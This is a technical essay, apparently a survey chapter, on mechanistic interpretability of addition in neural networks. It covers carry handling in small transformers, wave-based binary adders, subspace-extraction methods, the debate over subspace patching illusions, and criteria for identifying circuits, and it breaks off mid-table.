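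The number of parts in a "minimal" addition circuit depends on how the network was trained as well as on what it computes. In networks with 2,048 neurons in the layer, Sager and colleagues removed neurons one by one for as long as accuracy stayed above 95 per cent. This left between 33 and 98 neurons after ordinary training, and between 138 and 229 after training with equal signals.

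## What do networks trained on multi-digit addition compute?

In modular addition the network treats each number as a single symbol. In ordinary addition it receives digits in columns, and the columns depend on one another. Let $d_i$ and $d'_i$ be the two digits in column $i$, with the units as column 0, and let $c_i$ be the carry that enters the column. The answer digit $s_i$ and the next carry are

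$$s_i = (d_i + d'_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d_i + d'_i + c_i \ge 10\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $c_0 = 0$. Most columns settle their outgoing carry by themselves. If the two digits make eight or less, no carry leaves the column, and if they make ten or more, one always does. Only when they make exactly nine does the outgoing carry depend on the incoming one. A row of nines therefore passes a carry along. In 44,445 + 55,555 = 100,000, the 1 from the units travels through four columns, and lowering the first number by one changes every digit of the answer.

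Such cascades are rare in random sums, because two random digits add up to nine only one time in ten. Random tests are therefore a poor measure of whether a network can carry over long distances. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) describes models of an older type that added random numbers far longer than those in training with more than 99 per cent accuracy. After training on 20-digit numbers, they could usually carry through 20 columns but not through 30.

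Transformers face a further difficulty because they normally write the answer from left to right, starting with the digit that can depend on every column. According to *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), this forces the model to learn a more complicated function than the column-by-column method taught in school. A small transformer learned three-digit addition perfectly from about 2,500 examples when the answers in its training data were reversed so that the units came first, but it still made mistakes after seeing more examples in the usual order.

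### A one-layer transformer and the sums it gets wrong

Quirke and Barez (2023) analysed a transformer with one layer and three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers (*Understanding Addition in Transformers*). It was trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so it cannot have memorised the answers. They first listed what any correct method must work out for a pair of digits: the last digit of their sum (Base Add), whether they make ten or more (Make Carry 1), and whether they make exactly nine (Make Sum 9). Two further subtasks link columns: Use Carry 1 adds the carry from the column to the right, and Use Sum 9 passes a carry through a column whose digits sum to nine.

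Researchers overwrote the network's activations at one position at a time to find where it computes the answer. Overwriting a position before the "=" had little effect. Overwriting the "=" or any later position usually caused an error only in the digit the network was about to output. The network therefore computes each digit separately, in one step, just before outputting it.

Quirke and Barez propose that three heads and the MLP layer compute the thousands digit as follows. One head does Base Add on the thousands column, which has ten possible results. Another classifies the hundreds column by whether its digits produce a carry, sum to nine, or do neither. The third detects whether the tens column produces a carry. The MLP layer then maps each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations to an answer digit.

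The evidence for these roles is uneven. Ablating the head that does Base Add raised the loss on questions without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. This is good evidence for the Base Add head's role, although an appendix table assigns that role to a differently numbered head, with a loss of 4.7. The roles of the other two heads rest more on which digits they attend to and on how the parts would have to fit together. Quirke and Barez say they have no experimental proof for the lookup table in the MLP layer.

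Their account makes a risky prediction, however. If each digit depends on only three columns, a carry that starts further away cannot affect it. In 45 + 55, the hundreds digit comes out right because the three columns include the tens, which sum to nine, and the units, which produce a carry. In 445 + 555, the thousands digit should be 1. The hundreds and tens each sum to nine, but the units are not among the three columns, so the proposed algorithm computes no carry and outputs 0. The other digits are also 0, so its answer to 445 + 555 is 0.

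Quirke and Barez confirmed the weakness by sorting questions according to the subtasks they require and plotting the loss for each kind. The loss was low on simple cases such as 45 + 55 but high on cascades such as 445 + 555, even though they had added more cascades to the training data. A second model, with a different random seed, optimiser and answer format, had the same weakness. Their table of final losses is less helpful. Questions that need Use Sum 9 have the lowest average loss, and Quirke and Barez call these averages "not very informative".

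A rough calculation gives some independent support. The three-column rule fails when one column makes ten or more and the next two both make nine. In a five-digit sum this can happen in three places, each with probability 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, so the rule should fail on 1.35 per cent of random sums. In a follow-up study, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), a one-layer model for five-digit sums failed on 12,621 questions per million, or 1.26 per cent. The two rates may be close partly by luck, because the model's failure rate depends on how often cascades occur in the test questions, and because Quirke and Barez found that the network computes the first two answer digits by a somewhat different method, which they did not work out.

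### Two layers and a three-way carry

The follow-up study examined what a network needs to handle cascades. More cascades in the training data made a one-layer model learn faster but did not lower its final loss. Adding heads did not lower the loss either, but adding a second layer did. In a one-layer transformer, a head can read only the original symbols at other positions, while heads in a second layer can also read the results that the first layer computed there.

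The study first covered 44 models and now covers 46, trained on addition, subtraction or both. They differ in depth, number of digits and random seed. Two-layer models for five-digit addition made no mistakes in a million questions, and a 13-digit model made one. Results were less consistent for longer numbers, with 199 failures per million at 14 digits and 10 at 15. Subtraction was harder, and a ten-digit model trained only on subtraction failed 6,672 times per million.

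The accurate models replace the yes-or-no carry with a three-way classification called TriCase. A column's digits sum to eight or less (no carry), ten or more (a carry), or exactly nine (undecided until the lower columns are known). The five-digit model that the study describes in most detail starts this work before the question ends, classifying the hundreds and then the tens as it reads the second number. At the last digit it combines the tens with the units, and at the "=" it incorporates the thousands and ten-thousands. By then it has resolved any cascade of carries and can output the leading 1 or 0. In 44,445 + 55,555, the four columns above the units each sum to nine, so the carry from the units makes them all carry.

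This account was the researchers' third hypothesis. They dropped the first because the model seemed to have too few useful parts to implement it. The second was that the model used a compact method, storing each column's sum as a number from 0 to 18 and working out every answer digit at the "=". Experiments showed that it instead keeps computing digit sums one by one as it writes the answer. It also recalculates the tens carry while preparing the hundreds digit, and uses the earlier, more accurate result only where the two differ.

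The evidence differs from one subtask to the next. The main interventions are ablation and activation patching.

| Subtask | What it computes | Evidence from interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Base Add | Last digit of a column's sum | Ablation and patching: the heads sum the two digits and affect that column's answer digit |
| Carry One | Whether a column's digits make ten or more | Ablation and patching: the units carry changes the tens digit by 1 |
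| TriCase | Eight or less, nine, or ten or more | Ablation and patching: the heads respond to a carry in their own column and affect the higher digits |
| Resolved carry | The carry after any cascade | Ablation and patching in one model, then activation and path patching in a few representative models |
| Subtraction digits and borrows | The same steps for subtraction | Ablation, separately for each type of question |
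| Greater Than | Which of two digits is larger, to find the sign | Ablation, which flips the sign of the answer |

For TriCase, patching shows that a head responds to a carry, but not that it distinguishes three cases. The evidence for three cases comes from principal component analysis, which plots activations along the directions in which they vary most. For several heads, the plots show three clusters that match the three cases. For two others, they could fit either two cases or three. One head is also supposed to combine the tens with the units, but patching in the original analysis shows only that it responds to a carry from the units. The current version addresses this gap with path patching, which changes what one component passes to another while leaving other connections alone, and reports that the result confirms the resolved carry.

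The researchers use "verify" for this kind of causal check, as when they say they verify the Greater Than circuit with ablations that flip the answer's sign. This is a weaker sense than in software engineering, where verification can mean proving that a program is correct on every input. The researchers revised their pseudocode until it fitted their experiments, so its agreement with the earlier ablations was expected, and the patching results are the better test of it.

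The researchers ran some of the stricter tests only in part and others not at all. They examined attention heads much more closely than MLP layers, for which they had no comparable tool. They did the deeper patching only on representative models, but they claim that all the accurate models share a "circuit skeleton". No experiment replaced the heads inside the network with the pseudocode.

Models that both add and subtract raise a different problem for the name "addition circuit", because the parts that add are not reserved for adding. The researchers started some of these models from the weights of a trained addition model. In one example they inserted 48 nodes, each a head or MLP layer at a particular position. After training, 42 of these took part in addition, 40 in subtraction with a positive answer and 29 in subtraction with a negative answer. A head that had computed only digit sums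 now computed digit differences too. The researchers think it outputs all the candidate results and a later layer selects one according to the operation and the sign.

Networks encouraged during training to use few attention links can divide the steps of addition more clearly between layers. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), a four-layer model for two-digit sums matched up the digits in its first layer and computed the carry in its second. The evidence consists of attention patterns, which show where information could come from but not what the model does with it. There is even less causal evidence for large language models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cites work that detected carries with probes but did not show that the model uses them, and questions whether the addition circuits reported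 so far are unique or faithful.

### Binary addition without carries

A network can also add multi-digit numbers correctly without computing any carries. Primozic (2023), in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, trained small networks to add two 8-bit numbers, wrapping around at 256. Each network took the 16 bits as inputs and had to output the eight bits of the sum. A network with three layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons, 422 parameters in total, could get all 32,385 input pairs in the test right. Primozic had expected the network to imitate the logic gates of a computer's adder, which pass a carry from bit to bit, and had guessed that long carries might need at least eight layers.

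During training, Primozic repeatedly rounded weights that were close to simple values and let the network adjust, to make the weights readable. In the first layer of the resulting network, each bit's weight was twice that of the next lower bit, and the pattern was the same for both numbers. These weights turn a row of bits into a single quantity, as digital-to-analog converters do in audio equipment. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, the bits 101 become 5. Both numbers feed into the same neuron, so it adds the two quantities before applying its nonlinear function.

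That function is shaped like one period of a flattened sine wave, so the neurons' outputs rise and fall as the sum increases, with periods such as 4, 8 and 32. These waves are useful because the bits of a number also repeat as the number increases. The lowest bit repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, and so on up to 256, and each bit is 0 for the first half of its cycle and 1 for the second. The later layers combine the waves, shift them where necessary and flatten their peaks until the outputs are close to the two values that stand for 0 and 1.

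To compute 255 + 1, a conventional adder has to pass a carry through all eight bits. If each bit of the sum is treated as a wave, 256 is a multiple of every period, so each bit is at the start of its cycle and equals 0. The network therefore needs no separate step for the chain of carries or for the overflow. It adds perfectly, but a researcher would find no carry bit to patch.

The method resembles the use of waves in networks trained on modular addition, and the task is itself addition modulo 256. But the wave-shaped activation function favoured this method. Primozic had designed the function for earlier work on binary logic, and replacing it with an ordinary sine led to much the same solution. The evidence comes from reading weights and plotting neurons, without ablations. It is persuasive about how the first layer works but weaker for the later layers, where Primozic matched some combinations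 of waves to the required output only approximately.

### A digit that stands for a carry

A network may add correctly within its training range by using a rule that fails outside it. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056. These sums cover all 200 local rules that longer addition requires, one for each pair of digits with and without an incoming carry. If the model fails on three-digit sums, the cause is therefore not a step missing from its training data.

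The basic one-layer model got 92 per cent of the two-digit sums right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with extra zeros, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08 per cent. Different ways of encoding the digits' positions did not help. Adding sums in this longer layout to the training data raised accuracy on such sums to 44 per cent, but the model still got no genuine three-digit sums right in the main test.

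One reason is that the hundreds digit in a sum of two numbers below 100 can only be 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the tens produce a carry. A model can therefore output the carry from the tens as the hundreds digit without ever adding hundreds. The two methods give different results on larger numbers. The correct hundreds digit is 5 in 241 + 320 and 4 in 289 + 173, but the carry from the tens is 0 in the first sum and 1 in the second.

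On sums of this kind, the models gave the flag digit a much higher score than the correct digit. Shintani then added training examples aimed at this mistake, and the preference reversed. An equal amount of extra data without such examples did not reverse it, so the content of the examples caused the reversal. Attention also shifted from the lower digits towards the upper ones. The models now got the top two answer digits right in 69 per cent of three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, compared with almost none before.

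Complete answers were still right only 3 per cent of the time, because the model now attached the wrong lower digits to the correct upper ones. Training on the lower digits together with the correct upper ones helped most, and brought accuracy in a larger two-layer model to between 72 and 75 per cent. When the upper digits were correct, nearly all the remaining errors were in the tens digit, which tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. A last round of targeted examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66 to 82 per cent.

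These interventions on the training data show what a model's training was missing. They do not locate the carry flag in particular heads or weights, and Shintani says the study offers no "full weight-level circuit proof". The flag is therefore a well-supported description of the model's behaviour, but not yet a circuit in the sense of a subgraph.

### What "addition" can claim

A network can contain an addition circuit even if it works only on a limited range of numbers. Engineers call an electronic 8-bit adder an adder even though it handles only eight bits. Primozic's network has the same limit and handles every input within it correctly. The training data for the two-layer models of five-digit addition has no positions for a sixth digit, so failure on longer numbers would not show that their method for five digits is wrong.

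Shintani's models show why a claim about a circuit still has to include the range of numbers it covers. When both numbers are below 100, the rule "write 1 if the tens carry" gives the correct hundreds digit. A researcher who tested only such sums could find the parts of the network that follow this rule, show by ablation that they matter, and reasonably call them part of a two-digit addition circuit. But it would be false to say that these parts add hundreds, and the researcher could not discover the error by testing more two-digit sums.

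A model can also fail on longer sums while its carrying mechanism is intact. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes a model trained on three-digit sums that had all the parts of a general carrying method partway through training, then lost some of them as it specialised in three digits. Adding only 100 six-digit sums to the training set produced almost perfect six-digit addition. In another test, brief retraining on 500 six-digit sums changed the weights very little and gave 94 per cent accuracy on six-digit sums and 97 per cent on three-digit sums. This suggests that the model already had much of what it needed for longer sums, though the small change in weights does not prove that it used the same circuit before and after retraining.

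Unfamiliar patterns of carries can also limit a network, even when the sum has a familiar length. When the models in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) were extended to 20-digit sums, almost all their failures involved at least three carries, including two in a row. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tested carries without changing the length. Models that wrote their answers in reverse stayed generally accurate on sums such as 999 + 999, where every column carries, but did worse as the number of addends rose from two to four, which allows carries as large as 3.

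By this measure, Quirke and Barez's network has an addition circuit for five-digit sums in which a carry passes through at most one column whose digits sum to nine. The circuit can be relied on for 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one such column, but not for 445 + 555, where it passes through two.

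## Is a subspace that carries the sum a circuit?

Most researchers who study addition in neural networks look for the heads, neurons and weights that compute the sum. Schiffman's method, Algorithmic Core Extraction, instead searches a layer's activations for a small subspace that the task depends on, whichever parts of the network produce it. In networks trained on modular addition, this subspace carries the sum.

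### How core extraction works

The method combines two facts about a layer: the directions in which its activations vary, and the directions to which the output responds.

1. Run the network on $N$ inputs and record the layer's $D$ activations for each. Subtract the average and stack the results in a matrix $H$, with one row per input.
2. For each input, compute the Jacobian, a table of how much each output score would change if each activation changed slightly. Stack these tables in a matrix $J$.
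3. Multiply the two to get $HJ^\top$. An entry is large if an input moves the activations in a direction to which some output score is sensitive.
4. Apply singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple patterns ordered by strength: $HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ show how each pattern varies across the inputs, and $\Sigma$ contains the strengths.
5. Keep the first $r$ columns, $U_r$, and map them back into activation space. The core is the subspace spanned by $H^\top U_r$. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the core, the projector is $P = QQ^\top$, and $Ph$ is the part of an activation $h$ that lies in the core.

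An activation contributes to $HJ^\top$ only if it both varies and affects the output.

Schiffman then tests by ablation whether the core is sufficient (keeping only $Ph$) and necessary (keeping only $h - Ph$). In the modular-addition experiment, the core counted as sufficient if keeping it alone gave an accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the full network's, and as necessary if removing it left an accuracy of at most 2/53, twice the chance rate. Both tests apply to the subspace as a whole. Schiffman points out that passing them does not prove that every dimension of the core is necessary or that the rest of the activations contain no information about the task.

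### The cores of three networks that add

Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers, each from a different random seed, on half of the 2,809 possible pairs for addition modulo 53. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about epoch 800 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when all three networks reached 100 per cent. Cores that passed both ablation tests appeared at the same time.

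To see how a core was organised, Schiffman averaged its activations over all test pairs with the same answer, which gave one point $\bar r_c$ for each answer $c$. Least squares then gave the matrix $A$ that best satisfied

$$\bar r_{c+1} \approx A\,\bar r_c,$$

an "add 1" operation on the average points. The eigenvalues of $A$ describe what happens when it is applied repeatedly. A pair of complex eigenvalues inside the unit circle shrinks the points as it turns them, while a pair on the circle turns them without shrinking. Before grokking, the eigenvalues lay scattered inside the circle, and at grokking they moved onto it. Their angles were multiples of $2\pi/53$, as the Fourier algorithm would predict, although nobody had told the method to look for waves. The three networks used different frequencies, and each used more than the single one that the task strictly requires.

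Under constant weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 by epoch 20,000. They stayed compact in copies of the networks for which Schiffman switched weight decay off at epoch 900. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but the number that had to be removed to make the network fail rose steeply. At epoch 2,000, the first 10 dimensions were enough to keep the accuracy, but 18 had to be removed to destroy it.

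Weight decay penalises large weights, and it produces a larger core because it favours spreading the computation over all 26 available frequencies, which take up 52 dimensions. Suppose the right answer needs a lead of 1 and every frequency contributes equally. One frequency of strength 1 has a squared size of 1, while ten of strength 0.1 give the same lead with a total squared size of 0.1. A few frequencies are enough for correct answers, but a researcher has to delete nearly all of them before the network fails. The size of the core therefore depends on which test defines it and on how long the network trained.

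### A lookup table that passes the same tests

It does not follow that the networks add by rotating points in the core, and the following made-up network shows why.

Suppose $p = 5$ and the network has 12 activations. Five mark the value of $a$, with a 1 in one place and 0 elsewhere, five mark $b$ in the same way, and the last two start at 0. A hidden layer has 25 neurons, one for each pair $(a, b)$. The neuron for (2, 4) adds the markers for $a=2$ and $b=4$, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to 0, so it is active only for that pair. Its outgoing weights store the answer, 1, as the point at 72 degrees on a circle in the plane of the last two activations. The other 24 neurons store their answers in the same way, with answer $s$ at $72s$ degrees. The network's output layer uses only this plane and gives each candidate $c$ the score $\cos(72^\circ(s-c))$. The stored answer scores 1.00, its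 two neighbours on the circle 0.31 and the other two −0.81.

The plane passes every test. With only the plane left, the network gets all 25 sums right. Without it, every candidate scores 0 and the network can only guess. Core extraction finds exactly this plane, because the output depends on nothing else in the layer and, across all 25 pairs, the position on the circle does not correlate with $a$ alone or $b$ alone. "Add 1" is a rotation by 72 degrees:

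$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.309 & -0.951 \\ 0.951 & 0.309 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues lie on the unit circle. A matrix fitted only to the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 also predicts the step from 3 to 4 perfectly.

Yet no part of this network adds. Replacing the stored answer 1 for (2, 4) with 3 changes the output for that pair and leaves the other 24 answers as they were. If the table stored $a-b$ instead of $a+b$, the plane, the ablation results and the rotation would all be the same. The fit cannot detect the difference because it uses only the average point for each answer, and averaging discards $a$ and $b$. The network also never applies the matrix $A$, since no single sum requires it to move from one answer to the next.

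Schiffman's experiment has the same gap. Only a linear readout separates the core's layer from the output scores, so the network has already done the addition by that point. A core can show where the sum is and that the output depends on it, but not which operations write the sum into the subspace. The Clock and the Pizza, for instance, both end with the answers arranged on circles, so a core at this layer could not distinguish between them. A core also doesn't show which operations read the sum, unless the researcher traces the weights that lead out of the subspace.

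Under the 2020 definition, the plane is a feature without its connections. Adding the 25 neurons and their weights would make it a circuit in that permissive sense, because they form a subgraph that produces every correct answer. Someone who uses the term strictly would still not call it an addition circuit. Some researchers distinguish the subspaces they study from full circuits. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present their subspaces as carriers of task information "without implying full-circuit recovery".

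### What several networks show that one ablation cannot

A defender of cores can answer that the lookup table is artificial and that Schiffman has more evidence than a pair of ablations. First, the trained networks correctly added pairs they had never seen, which a table of the training pairs could not do. This is a good argument against memorisation, but it rests on the networks' accuracy, not on the core.

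The timing is further evidence, though the way it was measured weakens it. The networks had memorised the training pairs well before epoch 800, but the cyclic structure appeared only when they began to generalise. If memorised answers naturally settled on a circle, it might have appeared earlier. However, Schiffman computed the average points from test pairs, sorted by the correct answer. Before grokking, the networks got most of these pairs wrong, so the averages would have been muddled even if the memorised answers did lie on a circle. Repeating the fit on the training pairs would be a fairer comparison.

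Agreement between separately trained networks also rules out the possibility that the structure is a fluke of one run. Schiffman's clearest example is a simpler task, predicting a random sequence of four symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Three transformers, each with 64 activations, developed three-dimensional cores that were nearly perpendicular to one another. After a change of coordinates, the cores matched closely, with an average correlation of about 0.98. A matrix fitted to the steps from one position to the next had nearly the same eigenvalues as the random process: $0.75 \pm 0.25i$ in all three networks, and 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 where the true value is 0.50. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace left the accuracy unchanged. In this task the fitted matrix describes a step that the network goes through as it processes a sequence, whereas "add 1" does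 not describe such a step.

Schiffman also used the redundancy of the frequencies to predict how long grokking takes. If every usable frequency helps to push the network towards the general solution, the delay between memorising and generalising should be

$$\tau(p) = -\Omega \log\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{crit}}}{p}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay and $p_{\text{crit}}$ is a minimum modulus set by the architecture. Networks with moduli from 31 to 101 followed this curve closely, with a $p_{\text{crit}}$ of about 21. Networks with moduli of 11, 13 and 17 did not generalise within 50,000 training steps. An ablation of a single network gives no basis for such a prediction.

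All this makes it hard to dismiss the cores as artefacts, and it supports the claim that the networks represent answers as waves. But it does not show how the networks compute the sum, because three copies of the lookup table, with their planes turned in different directions, would also agree with one another perfectly. Schiffman aims to find what all solutions have in common, which sets aside ways they might compute the sum differently. Schiffman concedes that necessity, sufficiency and control are "an incomplete vocabulary for describing mechanism in a complex system".

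Schiffman partly connects subspaces for another task, indirect object identification, in which a language model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In six language models, Schiffman extracted one core at the repeated name and another at the last word, then fitted a linear map from the first to the second. When Schiffman replaced the first core with one from a sentence that repeated the other name, the map predicted between 61 and 87 per cent of the resulting change in the second. This is evidence that the two features are connected, as well as evidence for the features themselves. The equivalent for addition would be a map from the representations of $a$ and $b$ to the core that holds the sum. That map could not be linear, because waves in $a+b$ require products of waves in $a$ and $b$.

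### The subspace patching illusion

In the lookup table, the plane at least carries the answer. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a more serious failure, in which changing a subspace has the expected effect on the output even though the network does not normally use that subspace.

Their concern is activation patching along a single direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from input $A$ into input $B$ replaces the activations $h_B$ with

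$$h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

The patch can change the output as intended only if $v$ varies with the quantity of interest and also affects the output. But $v$ can be the sum of two directions that each have only one of these properties. The disconnected direction varies with the input but has no effect on later layers, while the dormant direction would affect the output but does not vary on normal inputs. Patching along their sum uses the variation in the disconnected direction to change the activation along the dormant direction, which then changes the output.

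Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input $x$. The hidden activations are $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The third unit carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. Patching from $x=5$ into $x=1$ along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, a direction that does not involve the third unit, changes the activations from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. The patch works by activating the second unit, a route that the network never uses, although the result makes it look as if the direction carries $x$.

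This direction also passes both of Schiffman's ablation tests. Keeping only the part of the activations that lies along it gives $(x/2, x/2, 0)$, and the output is still $x$. Removing that part leaves $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output is 0 for every input. Schiffman cites the paper as a reason to rely on causal ablations, but in this network the ablations would not reveal the problem. Core extraction would avoid the problem because it builds the core from activations that occur in the network. It returns the direction $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, which includes the working third unit along with the idle first one. In a real network almost every direction varies a little, so core extraction would give only partial protection.

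Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. The search found a direction in the eighth MLP layer, which earlier research had judged unimportant for this task. They mainly measured how far a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

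| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a disconnected part of the direction, meaning a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect. They expect such directions to be common, because at least three quarters of the dimensions in this layer's activations are disconnected. They recommend searching the residual stream, through which all the information at a position must pass, and also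 checking a subspace's role by other means.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who included developers of distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the check to the small network's third unit, which everybody agrees carries the signal. This unit's direction also has a disconnected part, because $(0,-1,2)$ cancels out in the output. When they removed that part, only 20 per cent of the effect remained, so patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8. They conclude that the check can reject a correct explanation, and that overlap with disconnected directions is an ordinary fact about the geometry of activations.

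Their objection is even stronger than they claim. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, so the check favours the wrong direction in this network. Rescaling what remains to length 1, as the definition of patching requires, restores the full effect of both directions, and the check then cannot distinguish them. However, this network's single output depends on only one direction, while the output of the MLP layer in GPT-2 Small can depend on up to 768, so the check has more directions to use there.

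Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a null result. They note that if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured preference for that name falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three such effects together would change the answer.

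The two sides disagree more about the label than about practice. Both found a direction in the residual stream that changes the answer in at least 70 per cent of cases, and neither holds that GPT-2 works out the order of the names in the MLP layer. The result with random weights is hard to reconcile with the view that such directions are discoveries about the model, since a direction that exists even when the layer has no learned weights is not evidence of what the layer has learned. Likewise, a researcher who trains a plane until patching it changes an adding network's sum has not yet shown that the network uses that plane.

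### Two subspaces in language models

Two studies of addition in language models differ in how much they explain beyond the subspace. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-instruct a few examples such as 5 → 8 and 20 → 23, followed by a new number. The model had to infer the rule, in this case "add 3", and apply it. The researchers varied the added number $k$ from 1 to 30.

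Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, three carried most of the information about $k$. The researchers averaged these heads' outputs for each $k$ and added them, together with $k$-independent signals from 30 other heads, to a prompt without any examples. The model then gave the right answer 79 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent when the prompt included examples. Reducing each head's output to six dimensions lowered accuracy only to 76 per cent. These six dimensions represent $k$ as waves. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 track its last digit, and waves with periods 25 and 50 track its approximate size. In prompts with examples, replacing the three heads' outputs with their averages over all values of $k$ reduced accuracy from 87 to 43 per cent. The heads are therefore important, but the model can evidently often answer correctly without them.

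Hu, Yin and colleagues also traced the signal backwards. The heads collect it mainly from the answer in each example, where the activations already indicate the difference between the two numbers. This partly explains how the signal gets into the subspace, but both arithmetic steps happen elsewhere. Earlier layers must have compared 5 with 8 to get 3, and some later operation must add 3 to the new number. The subspace carries one of the two numbers being added, and the study does not explain how the model adds them.

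The second study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), covers that step. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Goodfire, the interpretability company where the research took place, presented the result to a general audience as *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same machinery that it uses for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 to February. It also represents the months on a circle, but as with the lookup table, the circle is a poor guide to the computation, because the model does not find the answer by moving six steps along it. At the position where the answer forms, the inputs have been combined by layer 18, but a circle of months cannot be reliably detected until layers 22 to 25.

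Feucht and colleagues first located the sum by training subspaces in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. When they copied the values in the subspace from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model output the corresponding number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases. For "six months after August", this would be 14 or 114.

They then looked for the neurons that write to this subspace and found the 28 that Queloz and Beckmann discuss, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in the MLP layer. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period.

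The weights of these neurons also suggest how they combine two numbers. In this model, a neuron with weight vectors $g$, $u$ and $d$ adds

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)\,d$$

to the residual stream, where SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses most negative values. The neuron therefore multiplies two quantities, as the step from separate waves to a wave in the sum requires. In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number through $g$ and the other through $u$. One neuron's first factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. The outputs of all the neurons in a group add up to an arrow that points to the right place on their circle. In ordinary sums, every neuron's two factors respond to both numbers, so the division of labour is less clear.

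Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) had earlier proposed, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, that three language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with the Clock algorithm. They called their account a "representation-level explanation", although they also modelled some neurons. The word "circuit" fits the 28 neurons better than it fits a core or a helix, because Feucht and colleagues identified the inputs, the neurons that combine them and the subspace that receives the result.

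But the claim covers only one step. The 86 per cent was measured with every other layer intact. Most of the loss came from sums of two large numbers, so the set is probably missing some neurons with long periods. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model turns 14 into February. When they moved the sum along its circles to change the answer, they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. They take this as a sign that these features alone may not fully control what later layers do. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

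## Do ablation tests single out one circuit?

Ablation tests of sufficiency and necessity can rule out a bad proposal for an addition circuit. They may not identify one circuit as the right one, because a network may contain several sets of parts that would all pass.

### Three criteria and a redundant adder

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three criteria for a good circuit. They were studying how GPT-2 Small fills in "Mary" in a sentence about Mary and John, but the criteria apply to any task. Let $M$ be the full network, $C$ a circuit, and $C\setminus K$ the circuit without the components in the set $K$. Let $F(C)$ be the average performance when a researcher overwrites everything outside $C$.

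- Faithfulness: the circuit performs about as well as the network, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: the two also stay alike when both lose the same parts. For every subset $K$ of $C$, $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small.
- Minimality: every component matters in some situation. For each component $v$ in $C$, there is a set $K$ of other components in $C$ for which $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large.

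Consider a made-up network that adds two digits along two separate paths, left and right. Each path has a head that fetches the digits and a group of neurons that adds them. It gives the correct sum a score of 1 and every other number a score of 0, and the output layer adds the scores from both paths. Suppose that overwriting either part of a path with its average makes the path output its average scores. The average score for a number is the fraction of the hundred pairs of digits that add up to it, which is 0.08 for 7 and 0.10 for 9, the most common sum. The network still gets every sum right if one path is intact, but if both are averaged, it always answers 9 and is right 10 per cent of the time.

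| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest incompleteness score | Minimality score of the least useful part |
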